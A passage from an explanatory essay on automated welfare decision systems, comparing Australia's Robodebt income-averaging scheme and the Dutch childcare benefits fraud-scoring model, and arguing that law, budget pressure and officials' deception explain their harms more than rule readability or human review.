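The Robodebt rule was readable and still did enormous harm, but its readability helped people find the fault. The lawyers in 2014 and the tribunal members later could recognise, without reconstructing a statistical model, that a yearly average cannot establish what someone earned in a particular fortnight.

The people receiving the debts were in a worse position, because their notices did not explain the calculation. Baker could not find an explanation either. Even this simple rule was opaque to the people who needed to check its results. The power to change it lay with people who had reasons to keep it, not with those who understood it.

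To address both problems, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that agencies make their business rules and algorithms available to independent experts, and that managers have a process for reviewing and answering feedback from frontline staff.

Readability also helped in court. The Federal Court could declare that averaged income was not enough to establish a debt, and the same reasoning applied to hundreds of thousands of other people. A Dutch parent with a high score had no comparable argument, because they could not tell whether nationality had caused the score.

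Even a correct rule can become wrong when the law changes. In *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework*, the Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated another Australian system, which could cancel people's income support. Parliament had changed the law, but the responsible department had not updated its policies, processes and software to match, and took a long time to discover this. The department paused one type of cancellation in September 2024. A readable rule makes such a mismatch easier to find, provided someone compares the software with the law whenever the law changes.

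### Does a reviewer make an opaque model safe?

The Dutch case is strong evidence against this belief, because officials investigated the families the model selected and the harm still happened. But it does not show that review of an opaque model always fails. In Allegheny County, call workers often resisted faulty, unexplained scores, apparently because they could open the original records.

Dutch officials also had records to consult, including parents' contracts and payments. The important difference may have been what each group was looking for. Allegheny's workers had to decide whether a child might be in danger, and could use the records to decide that a score was misleading. The Dutch rules allowed officials to treat any formal mistake as grounds for an accusation of fraud, so more information could make things worse for an honest family by giving officials more chances to find a mistake.

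Explaining the score might have revealed the use of nationality, and suspending payments only after the review would have protected the families whom officials cleared. Neither change would have protected a family with a missing signature. Protecting that family required a rule that let officials correct a small mistake without reclaiming all the payments.

Robodebt's manual step suggests the same conclusion for readable rules. A reviewer can correct a wrong average by obtaining payslips, but not if their work ends before the software averages the income.

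Both cases are famous because they failed, so they cannot show how often similar designs cause harm. They do refute the claim that a readable rule or a human reviewer alone makes a system safe.

### Where law, politics and money explain more

The design of Robodebt explains how one mistake affected hundreds of thousands of people much better than it explains why the scheme continued for almost three years after the mistake became public. Newspapers were reporting many wrong debts by January 2017, so the people in charge could have learned of the problem without a better interface or a more alert reviewer.

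Budget targets are a better explanation. The government expected the package that included Robodebt to save 1.7 billion dollars over five years, mostly from Robodebt itself. The responsible minister had promised to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat". The Attorney-General's Department summarises evidence that officials were under intense pressure to deliver the savings and that one feared passing on bad news. The department running the scheme began the full online roll-out in September 2016 without properly evaluating its pilot. Haste partly explains this, but Nouws and colleagues found a related habit in Dutch public bodies, which tended to treat design as a linear process instead of returning to earlier choices.

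Deception also kept the scheme going. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) examined six people referred by the royal commission. It found that one official had intentionally misled another department in 2015, while the cabinet proposal was being prepared, and that another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It found that the other four had not engaged in corrupt conduct. In its response to the royal commission, the Australian Government said that Robodebt "was not an innocent mistake". That government had a political interest in saying so because it had replaced the one responsible, but the 2014 legal advice supports its view.

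In the Netherlands, coalition agreements in 2010 and 2012 promised more checks with fewer staff, according to Eychenne. The tax authority also had to show that its new fraud detection methods recovered enough money to cover their costs. This rewarded it for reclaiming money whether or not the fraud accusation was correct.

Amnesty International calls the model a small but important part of the scandal. A model that did not use nationality would have selected different families, probably fewer from minorities, but families with small mistakes in their paperwork would still have faced ruinous demands. The model partly explains which families suffered, but the law and the pressure to recover money better explain how severely they suffered.

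The design problem persisted after the Dutch government resigned. The Parliament's *What can the EU learn from the Dutch algorithm scandal?* reports that the country's data protection authority found public bodies, including municipalities and the police, still using discriminatory algorithms throughout 2023. In May 2026, a commission called for a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination (NL Times, 2026).
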